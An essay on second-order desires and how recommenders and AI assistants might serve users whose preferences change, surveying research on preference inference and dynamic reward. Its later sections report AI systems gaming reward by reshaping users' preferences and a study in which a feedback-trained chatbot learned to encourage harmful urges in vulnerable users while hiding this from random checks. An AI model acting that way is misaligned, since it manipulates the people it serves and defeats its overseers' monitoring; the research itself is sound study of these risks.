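The last case need not involve illness. A cleaner asks for higher pay, and her employer gives her a book about gratitude. Later she says she would like to want less. The book's advice may be sound, and she may have thought about it more carefully than her employer has, but he saves money if she follows it. Ji, following the anthropologist Arjun Appadurai, adds that people learn to aspire through role models, institutions and chances to experiment, and that the poor have fewer of these. The cleaner may never have had the chance to find out what else she might want, which is different from forming a desire and then giving it up.

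### Questioning a wish, and the reply to it

These cases suggest that someone asked to help has good reason to question a wish first if there is evidence that it comes from something the person who has it would not accept as a reason, such as starvation, panic or an employer's convenience. The need to ask is greater if acting on the wish would do serious or irreparable damage. Neither condition applies to the shopper's wish. At worst, she will miss some boots she would have liked, and she can start shopping again next week.

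Asking someone about a wish is also much easier to justify than refusing to help with it. A friend can ask the cleaner whether she would still want less if her pay went up, and then help her whatever she answers. To justify refusing, he would need to be confident that she is mistaken and that refusing would do less harm than helping. He can be confident of both in the case of the girl who is starving herself.

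Anti-paternalists answer that people have a right to run their own lives, and that outsiders are poor judges of those lives. John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to compel him. Mill did allow us to reason and even plead with him, so the principle counts more against refusals and pressure than against questions. He also limited it to people with mature faculties, so whether it covers someone who is seriously ill is open to dispute.

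But questioning a wish to want less can do harm too. A nun may have to explain her celibacy to every doctor she meets, while nobody treats a banker's wish for a second house as a possible symptom. Elizabeth Barnes (2009) raises a related worry in *Disability and Adaptive Preference*. Many disabled people say they are content with their bodies, but others dismiss this as adaptation, so nothing they say could count as evidence. Anyone who questions a wish should be able to say what answer would satisfy them. They should also be as ready to question a wish to want more, since advertising and envy can distort desires at least as easily as poverty can.

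### Who sets the ideal conditions?

Appealing to the person's idealised preferences seems to work for the scrupulous man and the cleaner, but it may not settle every case. Matija Franklin and his colleagues object that the ideal conditions, such as full information and time to think, are themselves second-order preferences, and not everyone shares them. *Recognising the importance of preference change* points out that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the emotional parts of their lives, and cites research in which emotional decisions were more consistent. A man who fell in love with the monastery during a night service might reject the suggestion to decide later, when he is calm, with a list of pros and cons.

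If the person sets the standards herself, they may have the same fault they are meant to correct. The starving girl may say that she thinks most clearly when she is hungry, and the scrupulous man may want to examine his conscience for another month. If someone else sets the standards, the anti-paternalist's objection applies again. Full information is also a problem for the novice, because on Paul's view he could get it only by living as a monk, and by then he would have changed.

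Franklin and his colleagues are right that no set of ideal conditions is neutral, but that doesn't make them all equally good. Watson would say that a person who prefers to decide when sober is judging what helps people see clearly, and such judgements can be true or false. There is plenty of evidence that drink and starvation impair thinking, whatever anyone prefers, but much less that people think more clearly in a calm mood than in a devout one.

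A wish to want less has a stronger claim to be followed if it persists under several standards that the person herself takes seriously. The shopper can check whether she still wants to stop wanting boots on a good day as well as after a credit card bill, alone as well as with her sister, and after a month without shopping. If her answer is the same each time, it matters little which conditions are ideal. If it changes, she has to decide which answer to trust, and her second-order desire doesn't take priority by default. Franklin and his colleagues say that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order one. Someone who loves clothes and only faintly wishes she cared less about them may do better to give up that wish.

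## Can an assistant tell that someone wants to want less?

The shopper can test her wish to stop wanting boots by asking herself about it on both good and bad days. An assistant has to learn of the wish before it can help, and most of its evidence is a record of what she did.

### What purchases and fasts leave out

Three women might each buy something online about four nights a week. The first loves boots and is glad that she does. The second craves them but regrets the craving. The third no longer feels much about boots either way, and opens the app at eleven out of a two-year habit.

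Suppose an assistant initially assumes that 60 per cent of such customers are enthusiasts, 25 per cent regret a craving and 15 per cent shop from habit (these numbers are invented). If all three groups are equally likely to buy on a given night, seeing a customer make one purchase, or a thousand, gives the assistant no reason to change its estimate of which group she belongs to. The extra data helps it predict what she will buy next, but not understand why she buys it.

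Abstaining is just as ambiguous. A monk might order only bread and lentils from a grocery service for forty days, but so might someone who dislikes cheese, someone short of money, or a girl who is starving herself. Brown draws on Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that observing people's choices is not enough to infer their preferences, and that other sources are needed, including introspection and discussion. In Brown's example, nobody can tell by watching a smoker light up whether he is enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed of buying another pack.

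The difficulty is general, because the same choices can fit different preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that buying ten apples and then two oranges could mean that someone values apples more, but it fits equally well with a utility function that gives a value of one to exactly that sequence. They cite a 2018 paper by Armstrong and Mindermann, who found that even a rule favouring simple explanations can't rule out that people systematically minimise what they prefer. Nobody believes this about people in general, but the shopper does act against her own wish most nights, and a system can't recognise that without some assumption from outside the data.

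An assistant could assume resource rationality, the idea that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. On this assumption, a choice made after long thought is better evidence of what someone prefers than a quick one. Buying winter boots after an hour of comparison would count for more than buying them in forty seconds late at night. This helps the assistant discount impulses, but a shopper can also spend an hour comparing boots she wishes she did not want.

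### Liking and endorsing

Ashton and Franklin set out the possibilities in a table with two rows and two columns:

| | Likes the thing | Dislikes the thing |
|---|---|---|
| **Likes having this preference** | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| **Dislikes having this preference** | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

Boots are a righteous pleasure for the enthusiast and a guilty pleasure for the shopper. A man who dislikes exercise and dislikes that about himself has a guilty hatred of it.

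Behaviour is at best evidence of what someone wants, not of whether they want to want it. A pianist who is troubled that she no longer wants to play and a former gambler who is glad that casinos bore him both stay away from what they used to love. An assistant that tried to revive the old interest would help the pianist and harm the gambler. A system can also misjudge the desire itself, since a fasting monk who avoids cheese may like it very much.

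Ashton and Franklin ask, but don't answer, whether people who enjoy something as a guilty pleasure tend to like different things from people who simply enjoy it. If they do, a recommender might pick out the shopper by what else she looks at, such as articles about clearing out a wardrobe.

A system that put everyone in the right cell still could not identify whom to help, because not everyone with a guilty pleasure wants to lose it. Ashton and Franklin use the term "conative preference" for a wish about what one will want in future. People also have preferences about how their desires change, which Ashton and Franklin call preference-change preferences. The shopper might be happy to lose her interest in boots by taking up drawing, but object if the app secretly showed her ugly boots until she lost interest.

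Ashton and Franklin think a recommender can go wrong by changing what people want against their conative preferences, or by preventing them from changing when they would like to lose a desire. The shopper's feed does the second, although most worries about recommenders are about the first.

### Frustration by design

Brown argues that recommender systems frustrate second-order desires because of how they are designed. On Brown's account, people are true to themselves partly by acting on desires they endorse. To support this, a recommender would have to identify those desires. But it relies mainly on clicks, likes, comments and viewing time, which correlate poorly with what people endorse. It will therefore keep serving desires that its users would rather not act on, even if nobody at the company means to exploit them.

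Brown describes a user who scrolls past one video and stops at another for twelve seconds. The user may like such videos and want more of them. Or the second video may only have caught his eye, and he may have no preference between the two, prefer the one he skipped, or think both a waste of time and want something else. He may have watched it because he hated it. Or he may not have been watching at all, because his spouse had started talking to him.

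The simplified ranking formula that Brown quotes multiplies expected viewing time by four. Suppose it measures time in seconds, and those twelve seconds raise the expected viewing time for the next similar video by three seconds. That video's score then rises by 12 points, whichever of the six descriptions is true.

Brown concludes that nobody can infer second-order desires from behavioural data. This is convincing for clicks and viewing time, but too strong for behaviour in general. The shopper also unsubscribes from sale emails, deletes the app on Sunday and reinstalls it on Tuesday, and sends boots back unworn. Many people who can set binding limits on their phone use choose to do so. An enthusiast would seldom do any of these things. When people restrict their own future options, they give evidence of second-order desires that ordinary purchases don't provide.

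### What avoiding a menu reveals

Economists have a precise way to interpret such restrictions. In *Temptation and Self-Control*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) consider someone who decides in the morning where to have lunch. She prefers a healthy meal, but knows that by lunchtime she will crave something else. In choosing a restaurant she is choosing between menus, and that choice can reveal her temptation even if the meal she later orders does not.

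They assign two numbers to each dish. The commitment value, u, shows how good she thinks the dish is when she can settle the matter in advance. The temptation value, v, shows how strongly it will pull at her when it is in front of her. The value of a menu A is:

U(A) = max(u + v) − max v

The first term is the highest total of u and v for any dish on the menu, and she will choose the dish with that total. The second is the temptation value of the most tempting dish, whether she eats it or not. Suppose salad has u = 4 and v = 0, while cake has u = 1 and v = 2.

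| Menu | What she eats | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad only | Salad | (4 + 0) − 0 | 4 |
| Salad and cake | Salad | (4 + 0) − 2 | 2 |
| Cake only | Cake | (1 + 2) − 2 | 1 |

She eats salad at either of the first two restaurants, so someone who saw only her lunches would think cake made no difference to her. But she is two points worse off when cake is available, because resisting it takes effort. If she goes out of her way to reach the restaurant without cake, she reveals that its availability makes her worse off. In standard economics, an extra option can't make anyone worse off, because they can ignore it.

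If cake were more tempting, with v = 4, its total would be 5 against 4 for salad, so she would eat the cake. The mixed menu would then be worth 5 − 4 = 1, the same as a menu of cake alone, so she would gain nothing from having salad on it.

The method depends on an axiom called set betweenness, under which she ranks the combination of any two menus between them or level with one of them. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini object in *Temptation Driven Preferences* that this rules out plausible kinds of temptation, and Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge some exceptions themselves. Temptations might add up, so that ten desserts in a room are harder to bear than any one of them alone, or they might vary unpredictably from day to day. A sale page with four hundred boots looks more like these exceptions than like a menu with one cake.

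A more serious limit is that avoiding a menu shows that something tempts the shopper, but not whether she wants to stop being tempted. Suppose a pill could reduce the temptation value of cake to zero. The mixed menu would then be worth 4, the same as the menu without cake, so by this calculation the pill and the cake-free restaurant are equally good. But a woman who loves cake on Sundays would choose the restaurant and refuse the pill, while someone who is tired of thinking about cake would want the pill even if she never had to pass a bakery again. Gul and Pesendorfer did not set out to distinguish these women. In their model, a person's preferences stay the same from morning to lunchtime, and she has no preferences about what they should become.

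Similarly, the lock on the shopper's bank card is good evidence that she wants to resist buying boots at night, but weak evidence that she wants to stop wanting them.

And the commitment value doesn't always measure what is good for someone, or even what she would endorse after thinking it over. The girl who is starving herself would also cross town to avoid a restaurant that serves cake.

### The host who refills the bowl

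People scrolling through a feed rarely choose between menus, because the next item simply appears. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest has eaten nearly all of them. The guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. The paper's model assumes throughout that the platform is run only to benefit its users. It still fails to do so because it measures benefit by what they consume.

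In their model, each user has an impulsive side, system 1, and a forward-looking side, system 2. After each item, system 1 moves on to the next one with probability p, without consulting system 2. They call p the content's moreishness. System 2 gets an average value v from each item for as long as it is interested, and after each item its interest continues with probability q. Time spent elsewhere would be worth W per item. On average, this gives:

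Items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the items that system 2 wanted to see. The second part covers the time after system 2 wants to stop, when the user keeps scrolling and loses W with every item. If the total benefit would be negative, system 2 stays away from the platform.

Take v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, and let the platform make its content steadily more moreish:

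| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

The platform can observe only session length, which grows until the user quits without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when content varies only in moreishness, meaning how strongly it tempts the user to continue, the content that maximises engagement always leaves the user with no benefit.

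A platform could also lengthen sessions by holding system 2's interest for longer. If p stays at 0 and q rises to 14/15, the user again views 15 items, but her benefit is now 7.5. A 15-item session could therefore be worth a great deal to her or nothing, and the platform cannot tell which from the session's length. A browser add-on that re-ranked her feed for her would face the same problem if it could see only her activity.

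Kleinberg and colleagues say that making content more moreish can help users up to a point, because content that grips people is sometimes also better. They suggest using surveys to find that point. A platform could check whether people report more satisfaction after longer sessions, or ask how long they had wanted to stay. With p at 5/6, the user in the example would say that she wanted 10 items and saw 15. The platform shouldn't simply minimise this regretted use, because it would also be zero for someone who never visits.

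The model treats system 2's preferences as the person's real ones, but Huckleberry Finn's case gives some reason to doubt this. The model also doesn't represent a wish to change one's desires. For example, the enthusiast may regret the last five items because it is past midnight and still be happy with her love of boots.

### What people say about their feeds

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and hid the page so that nobody saw them early. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets at random and asked, for every tweet, whether the person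 wanted to see tweets like it.

People rated the tweets picked by the engagement-based algorithm only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the chronological feed, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed. Their behaviour showed a preference for that feed that their ratings barely supported and, for political tweets, contradicted.

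The algorithm also selected angrier tweets. Readers saw more anger in the tweeters than they did in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. People felt worse about the other political side after reading the political tweets the algorithm chose.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost all the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

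Asking people what they want in a survey doesn't necessarily make them more reflective about it. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly a deliberate preference and not just a reflex. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked for engagement. A larger pool might have included civil tweets from political opponents that people would have welcomed. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

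The study supports asking the shopper what she wants, because people's answers can contradict their behaviour. But its question was about tweets, so the answers only show what content people say they prefer. If an app asked her at 11:40 p.m. whether she wanted to see more boots like these, she might truthfully say yes, even if she also wished she wanted them less.

### Reasons instead of rankings

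One response is to collect better preferences, including preferences about preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong starting point, because people construct them from reasons and values. A preference ranks one option above another without including the reason, so a system that has learned the preference can't determine how it should apply to new cases.

They suggest modelling a decision in three stages: evaluate, commensurate and decide. The shopper first judges the boots by separate standards, such as comfort, beauty, cost and the kind of evening she wants to have. She then weighs these judgements against one another, if she can, and acts on the result. Beauty may count for nearly everything at 11:40 p.m., but cost may matter more by breakfast. A system that recorded only her purchase would infer that she prefers boots to money. One that modelled the stages could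 infer that she values quiet evenings and forgets this at night. It could then apply the same value to lamps or handbags, even if she had never mentioned them.

The middle stage may also fail. Sometimes a person can't say that one option is better than another, or that they are equally good, and giving each option a single score hides this. The novice choosing between a bank and a monastery may be in that position, and an assistant that scored each life would then be inventing an answer.

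*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) applies a similar argument to second-order desires. It argues that a ranking of preferences mixes values with addictions, fads and social pressure, and gives no way to tell them apart. In its view, adding second-order preferences doesn't solve this, because someone still has to decide what counts as full information, or which choices to set aside as the product of addiction. Those decisions require an account of what is worth caring about, and so does choosing which of infinitely many comparisons to ask about. For example, a system that only asks the shopper to compare pairs of boots will never learn that she would rather be drawing.

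They propose "thick models of value", which include some account of what a value is and how it connects to other values. The best-developed example is an interview method by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, who define values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". A chatbot asks people how ChatGPT should respond to a difficult request, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and then asks what they would pay attention to in choosing. Some people first said, citing the Bible, that ChatGPT should tell her not to have the abortion. On reflection, they paid attention to whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience, and how her choice related to her own faith and conscience. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent thought that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

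This method could reveal things about the shopper that no ranking would. If asked what she pays attention to on a good evening, she might describe losing track of time over a drawing. But the 89 per cent were judging whether a collective procedure was fair, so their answers aren't evidence that the interviews captured each person's values correctly. Edelman and colleagues also acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical.

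The method filters out slogans and purely instrumental aims, so its definition of a value can exclude things that people care about. If a desert monk said he fasted because his elder told him to, an interviewer might take this for a slogan and lead him towards "discipline" or "spiritual growth" as the underlying value. But the monk may have obeyed in order to stop looking for reasons of his own, as John the Dwarf did when he watered a dry stick for three years.

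### What a conversation adds

An assistant can come closer to what Sen recommended by talking to the shopper. It can ask whether she wants to resist the boots, want them less, want something else or be less attached to things in general. It can also ask why, and she can correct it. Brown is hopeful about recommenders that people can talk to, though many users ignore the controls that platforms already provide. As Brown notes, those controls are buttons such as "see fewer posts like this", and people may be more willing to talk.

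An assistant that can hold a conversation may still never ask whether a user wants to want less. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) discusses Iason Gabriel and colleagues' definition of a good AI assistant as one that acts in line with the user's expectations and avoids surprising her. If the shopper buys boots most nights, finding her more boots is the least surprising thing the assistant could do. But Gabriel and colleagues allow an assistant to suggest new behaviour if it asks permission first.

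A single sentence can outweigh years of purchases. Return to the three kinds of customer, and suppose that the assistant has these further estimates, also invented:

| Customer | Starting share | Chance of saying unprompted "I wish I shopped less" | Chance of agreeing when asked "Do you wish you shopped less?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 60% | 2% | 40% |
| Regrets the craving | 25% | 30% | 80% |
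| Shops from habit | 15% | 5% | 60% |

The assistant updates the shares by multiplying each one by the chance of hearing the sentence from that kind of customer, then dividing each result by their total. If a customer says unprompted that she wishes she shopped less, the probability that she regrets a craving is 0.075/0.0945, or about 79 per cent. If she only agrees when asked, it is 0.20/0.53, or about 38 per cent. Agreement is weaker evidence than a similar unprompted statement because many contented people will politely agree that they ought to shop less.

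Edelman and colleagues argue that in a long conversation it becomes hard to separate what a user would have said herself from what the system suggested and she accepted, and the system may treat her acceptance as proof of her values. They add that follow-up questions only postpone the problem, because the system still needs some standard for what counts as a good account of her values.

A question can also create a desire. Brown imagines a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents, and who becomes frustrated with it only when a colleague asks whether she had always seen herself as a lawyer. Thinking about the question, she comes to want to be a painter. She had no such desire before he asked, but he may well have done her a favour. If an assistant asked the shopper a similar question, her answer might be sincere and worth acting on, but the assistant would be wrong to record it as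 something she had wanted all along.

Statements can have the same effect as questions. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender tell users what it has learned about them, such as that they like musicals from the 1970s, so that they can confirm or reject it. As a real example of how such information can help, Brown cites Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after noticing what Netflix and Spotify kept recommending to her. But Brown also imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who sees many posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she behaves like a conservative, dislikes this in herself and sees less of her conservative relatives. The posts may have appeared only because of the neighbourhood she lives in, in which case she has formed a second-order desire to be rid of a trait she never had.

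An assistant can reduce these risks by asking open questions before specific ones, and by asking as readily whether someone wants more of something as whether she wants less. It can also record who raised the subject. If the assistant suggested in January that the shopper might like to stop buying boots at night, her agreement is weak evidence that she wants to. If she brings the subject up herself in March, that is better evidence, though by then nobody may be able to tell whether she already had the wish or got it from the assistant.

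## Which version of the user should an assistant serve while desires are changing?

Suppose the shopper has told her assistant explicitly that she wants to stop desiring boots. If the assistant succeeds, she will want different things when she judges the result than she did when she asked. Tonight she would enjoy buying boots and find an exercise in resisting them tedious, but in a month she might be glad she did the exercise and no longer care about the boots. The assistant has to go by either her present judgement or her later one, and the choice can determine whether it helps her change or sells her another pair.

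*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example. Alice has health problems, so she tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant can't obey both instructions. It has also been talking to her in the meantime, so it may have helped bring about the second one.

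### One event, several scores

Engineers often model an AI system's decisions as a Markov decision process. The system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function scores that step. The system looks for the plan with the highest total score under this single reward function, which never changes.

Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ (theta), which includes anything that affects how they evaluate events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Their dynamic-reward model has these parts:

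- s, the state of the world
- θ, the person's cognitive state
- a, the AI system's action
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the action leads to a new state of the world s′ and a new cognitive state θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that someone in cognitive state θ gives to the step

Each θ has its own reward function, so the same event can have several scores. The system can also influence how later events are scored, because its actions can change θ.

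In their main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or leave him alone. He becomes a conspiracy theorist if it shows them to him, and otherwise keeps his original views or goes back to them.

| | Leave him alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original views | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system scores each step by what Bob thinks at the time. Over three steps, showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and leaving him alone scores 30. Converting him is therefore the best plan by this measure, and the gap widens over longer periods, although he would have been appalled beforehand. Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous, because no plan is best by both Bob's original scores and his scores after conversion.

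Most people will side with the original Bob, but Carroll and colleagues show that a different story with the same numbers can change our minds. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she hates the nudges. Once she has exercised, she wants them, even for future evenings when she will be too tired to want them. We may be inclined to side with the energetic Diana, although Carroll and colleagues add that the tired Diana might be right to want some peace. No formula that uses only the numbers can tell the system both to leave Bob alone and to nudge Diana.

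One reply is that the numbers leave out important facts, such as that the conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description would help, but doubt that designers could collect all the relevant information. Their doubt is plausible for a social media feed, which influences hobbies, travel and politics at once. A shopping assistant has fewer kinds of influence, and its designers could reasonably ask customers about the main ones.

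### The shopper over ten evenings

The shopper's case works in the same way. Suppose that each evening her assistant can help her buy boots, do nothing, or take her through a training exercise. She would score these options as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Buy | Do nothing | Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| While craving | 5 | 0 | −2 |
| Once content | 1 | 6 | 6 |

In this example, one evening of training makes her content for good, and without it the craving stays. Real training is slower, but this assumption keeps the arithmetic simple.

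| Whose scores the assistant uses | Buy every evening | Train once, then do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Hers on each evening, over 5 evenings | 5 × 5 = 25 | −2 + 4 × 6 = 22 |
| Hers on each evening, over 10 evenings | 10 × 5 = 50 | −2 + 9 × 6 = 52 |
| Hers at the start, over 10 evenings | 10 × 5 = 50 | −2 + 9 × 0 = −2 |
| Hers at the end, over 10 evenings | 10 × 5 = 50 | 10 × 6 = 60 |

If the assistant uses her scores on each evening, the better plan depends on how many evenings it plans for, and that number is unrelated to which desire she endorses. The two plans tie at eight evenings, so an assistant that plans for a week will sell her boots and one that plans for a fortnight will train her.

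If the assistant uses the scores a woman gives at the start, training looks terrible. She craves boots and gives an evening without them a zero, so nine contented evenings add nothing. Training looks ideal if the assistant uses her scores at the end, because by then she approves even of the exercise she disliked.

The assistant could instead look for a plan that she would score at least as high as doing nothing, whether she is craving or content. Over ten evenings, doing nothing scores 0 by her craving scores and 60 by her content scores. Buying every evening scores 50 and 10, so it fails on the content scores. Training once scores −2 and 60, so it fails on the craving scores. Combining buying and training doesn't help, because each purchase loses five points on the content scores that no other action can recover. That leaves only doing nothing, so she keeps craving boots and gets neither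 the boots nor the training.

Like Pettigrew's weighted average, these sums treat a 5 from a craving woman and a 6 from a contented one as if they were on the same scale. If she had scored training at −5 instead of −2, buying would have won over ten evenings, by 50 to 49. Carroll and colleagues point out that adding up scores this way also invites a kind of tactical voting. The original Bob could protect himself by scoring conspiracy theories at −10,000, and the converted Bob could respond with an even more extreme score.

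It is also debatable whether a craving is a different set of preferences or just a mood. Someone who doesn't want breakfast because they have just eaten has hardly changed their values. Carroll and colleagues agree, but say that current reward-learning methods can't reliably separate preferences from hunger, bias or passing emotion. A system that learned the shopper's scores at 11:40 p.m. and again at breakfast would get different numbers, whether the craving was a preference or a mood.

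### Eight objectives and their faults

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give such a system.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Best plan for the shopper over ten evenings | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Train | Changing people can pay if there is time to benefit |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Train | Any influence is acceptable if the person ends up approving |
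| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Buy | It entrenches early preferences and can still lead to unwanted change |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at each step without the system | Buy | The system can't help people develop better than they would have alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, using only plans that leave their development as it would have been | Buy | The same, and often little is possible except inaction |
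| Myopic reward | The person's now, for one step only | Buy | The system is less capable and misses delayed harm |
| Privileged reward | Those of one chosen version of the person | Buy if the craving version counts; train or do nothing if the content version does | Someone has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Those of every version, none of which may score the plan below inaction | Do nothing | Inaction may be the only plan that passes |

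ParetoUD is short for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability. Among the plans that are unambiguously desirable, the system picks one that it can't improve for any version of the person without making it worse for another.

Natural shifts, constrained real-time and myopic reward are all meant to stop AI systems from reshaping people, yet under each of them the shopper gets boots for ten evenings. Her craving would have continued without the assistant, so these objectives protect it. They would also protect the original Bob. An objective that keeps an AI system from changing people preserves whatever desires they have, including the ones they want to lose.

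Existing systems roughly match some of these objectives, though Carroll and colleagues stress that the matches rest on simplifications. A recommender that maximises clicks over time is close to real-time reward, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. RLHF is closer to final reward, since annotators compare answers after reading them and may prefer one because it flattered them or hid information. A developer who learns someone's preferences once and then trains a system on them for a long time is using something like initial reward.

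With initial reward, a system can't gain by changing the user's scores, because it treats them as fixed. But this can also trap people in the desires they started with. If a man in therapy starts out approving of his own unhealthy thoughts, a chatbot trained on his initial scores will go on encouraging them, even if he was about to question them.

In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), who work at Google DeepMind, model how an assistant could hold people to their past values in this way. In simplified form:

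Pull on the user = α × (assistant's estimate of her values − her values now)

New estimate = (1 − λ) × old estimate + λ × her values now

Here α measures how strongly the assistant influences the shopper, and λ how quickly it updates its estimate of her interest. Suppose she has reduced her interest in boots from 1 to 0.4, but the assistant still estimates it at 1. With α at 0.2 and λ at 0.1, the assistant raises her interest to 0.52, while its estimate falls only to 0.94. After another round, her interest is about 0.60. She may not notice, because a small gap between her values and the estimate keeps her trusting the assistant. Tomašev and colleagues assume this influence and don't measure it, so the model shows what would happen if assistants influenced people this way. They recommend assistants that adapt faster.

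An assistant that maximizes initial reward can also change the user it serves. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that uses his initial scores pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he now hates it. In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one less than he aims for. The assistant can get him to two by frightening him about dehydration until he aims for three. This would be a complete success by his original scores, but the frightened Charlie is worse off than before. A novice who longs to be a monk could end up like Derek if his assistant kept serving that longing after he had lost it.

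Changing how far ahead a system plans doesn't settle the matter either. Over a short period, a system has less time to influence anyone and less to gain from it, but it will choose clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the user's trust later. Over a long period, the later harms count, but so do the later gains from changing someone. Carroll and colleagues consider cases with two cognitive states and a one-way change between them. They prove that if the average real-time score after the change is higher than the best average without it, the best plan over a long enough period always includes the change. The shopper meets this condition because her average is 6 after the change and 5 without it. If she scored each purchase at 7 while craving, the best plan would never include training, and an assistant that could also make a contented woman crave boots would have a reason to do it.

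### Scoring the change itself

Under privileged reward, doing nothing for ten evenings oddly scores 60 in the table, the same as training, even if the designer uses the contented shopper's scores. The shopper would score an evening without boots at 6 if she were content, and that 6 is counted even though she isn't.

The numbers include her scores for boots, idle evenings and exercises, but not for her wish to stop wanting boots. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a person's second-order desires appear in the model only indirectly, when influencing the person happens to be the best plan by that person's own scores. They suggest letting people score the change from one cognitive state to another.

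Suppose that the shopper, while craving, also gives a one-time 10 points to becoming content, and that once content she doesn't object to the change. Training and then doing nothing now scores −2 + 10 = 8 by her craving scores and 60 by her content scores. Doing nothing from the start scores 0 and 60. Training therefore passes the ParetoUD test, and doing nothing is no longer the best plan that passes. Any value above two points for becoming content would have given the same result. The case looked ambiguous mainly because her wish to become content was missing from the model.

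The assistant serves her wish less well if it uses only her scores at the start. Training on the first evening scores 8, still far below the 50 for buying boots every evening. The best plan is now to buy boots for nine evenings and train on the tenth, which scores 45 + 8 = 53. Augustine asked for a similar delay when he prayed for chastity.

This doesn't justify Bob's system, because the original Bob has no wish to become a conspiracy theorist. Diana's case is harder. If she signed up for the trainer on a morning when she felt energetic, she did ask for the nudges, but she was in a different state then than when she receives them.

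An assistant that counted such wishes would also have to tell a real change of mind from an inconsistent answer. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people to choose which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the choices over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answer to the same choice 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Some seemed to have settled on a simpler way of deciding, but others varied with no clear pattern. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should then follow the earlier answer, the later one or neither. If the shopper wants to stop on Monday and doesn't on Thursday, her answers may reflect inconsistency rather than two versions of her, and the assistant would do better to ask again than to start training her.

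### Preferences that are easier to satisfy

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the dynamic-reward paper, had warned in 2019 about systems that maximise the satisfaction of people's future preferences. Such a system can succeed by giving people what they want or getting them to want what is easier to supply. Soothing Alice's worries about her health might satisfy her more than encouraging her to eat well, so her assistant could leave her eating badly but truly satisfied.

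Carroll and colleagues also describe a cooking video game in which a person and a robot work together. The person comes to enjoy whichever job they have been doing. Every dish needs three onions, delivered one at a time, but only one plate, so someone who likes delivering onions has more to enjoy. A robot that maximises the person's real-time reward could block the way to the plates until the person gives up, starts carrying onions and learns to like it.

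Epictetus also taught people to want what they could be sure of having, so easily satisfied preferences are not bad in themselves. But he used arguments that his students could reject, and he thought the new desires were better ones. A system rewarded for any change that makes users more satisfied is rewarded whether it persuades them with good arguments or blocks what they want until they stop wanting it.

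In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training leads to such behaviour. They took a small chatbot that had already had safety training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist to users who had a strong urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and who gave it good ratings when it supported the urge. At first, almost all of its advice was sensible. Within a few rounds of training it was encouraging them, and later it offered tips.

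In a further test, only 2 per cent of the users rewarded this kind of encouragement. Their background descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. The chatbot learned to recognise the vulnerable users and encourage them, but still gave everyone else good advice. A check of a random sample of its conversations would probably have missed the problem.

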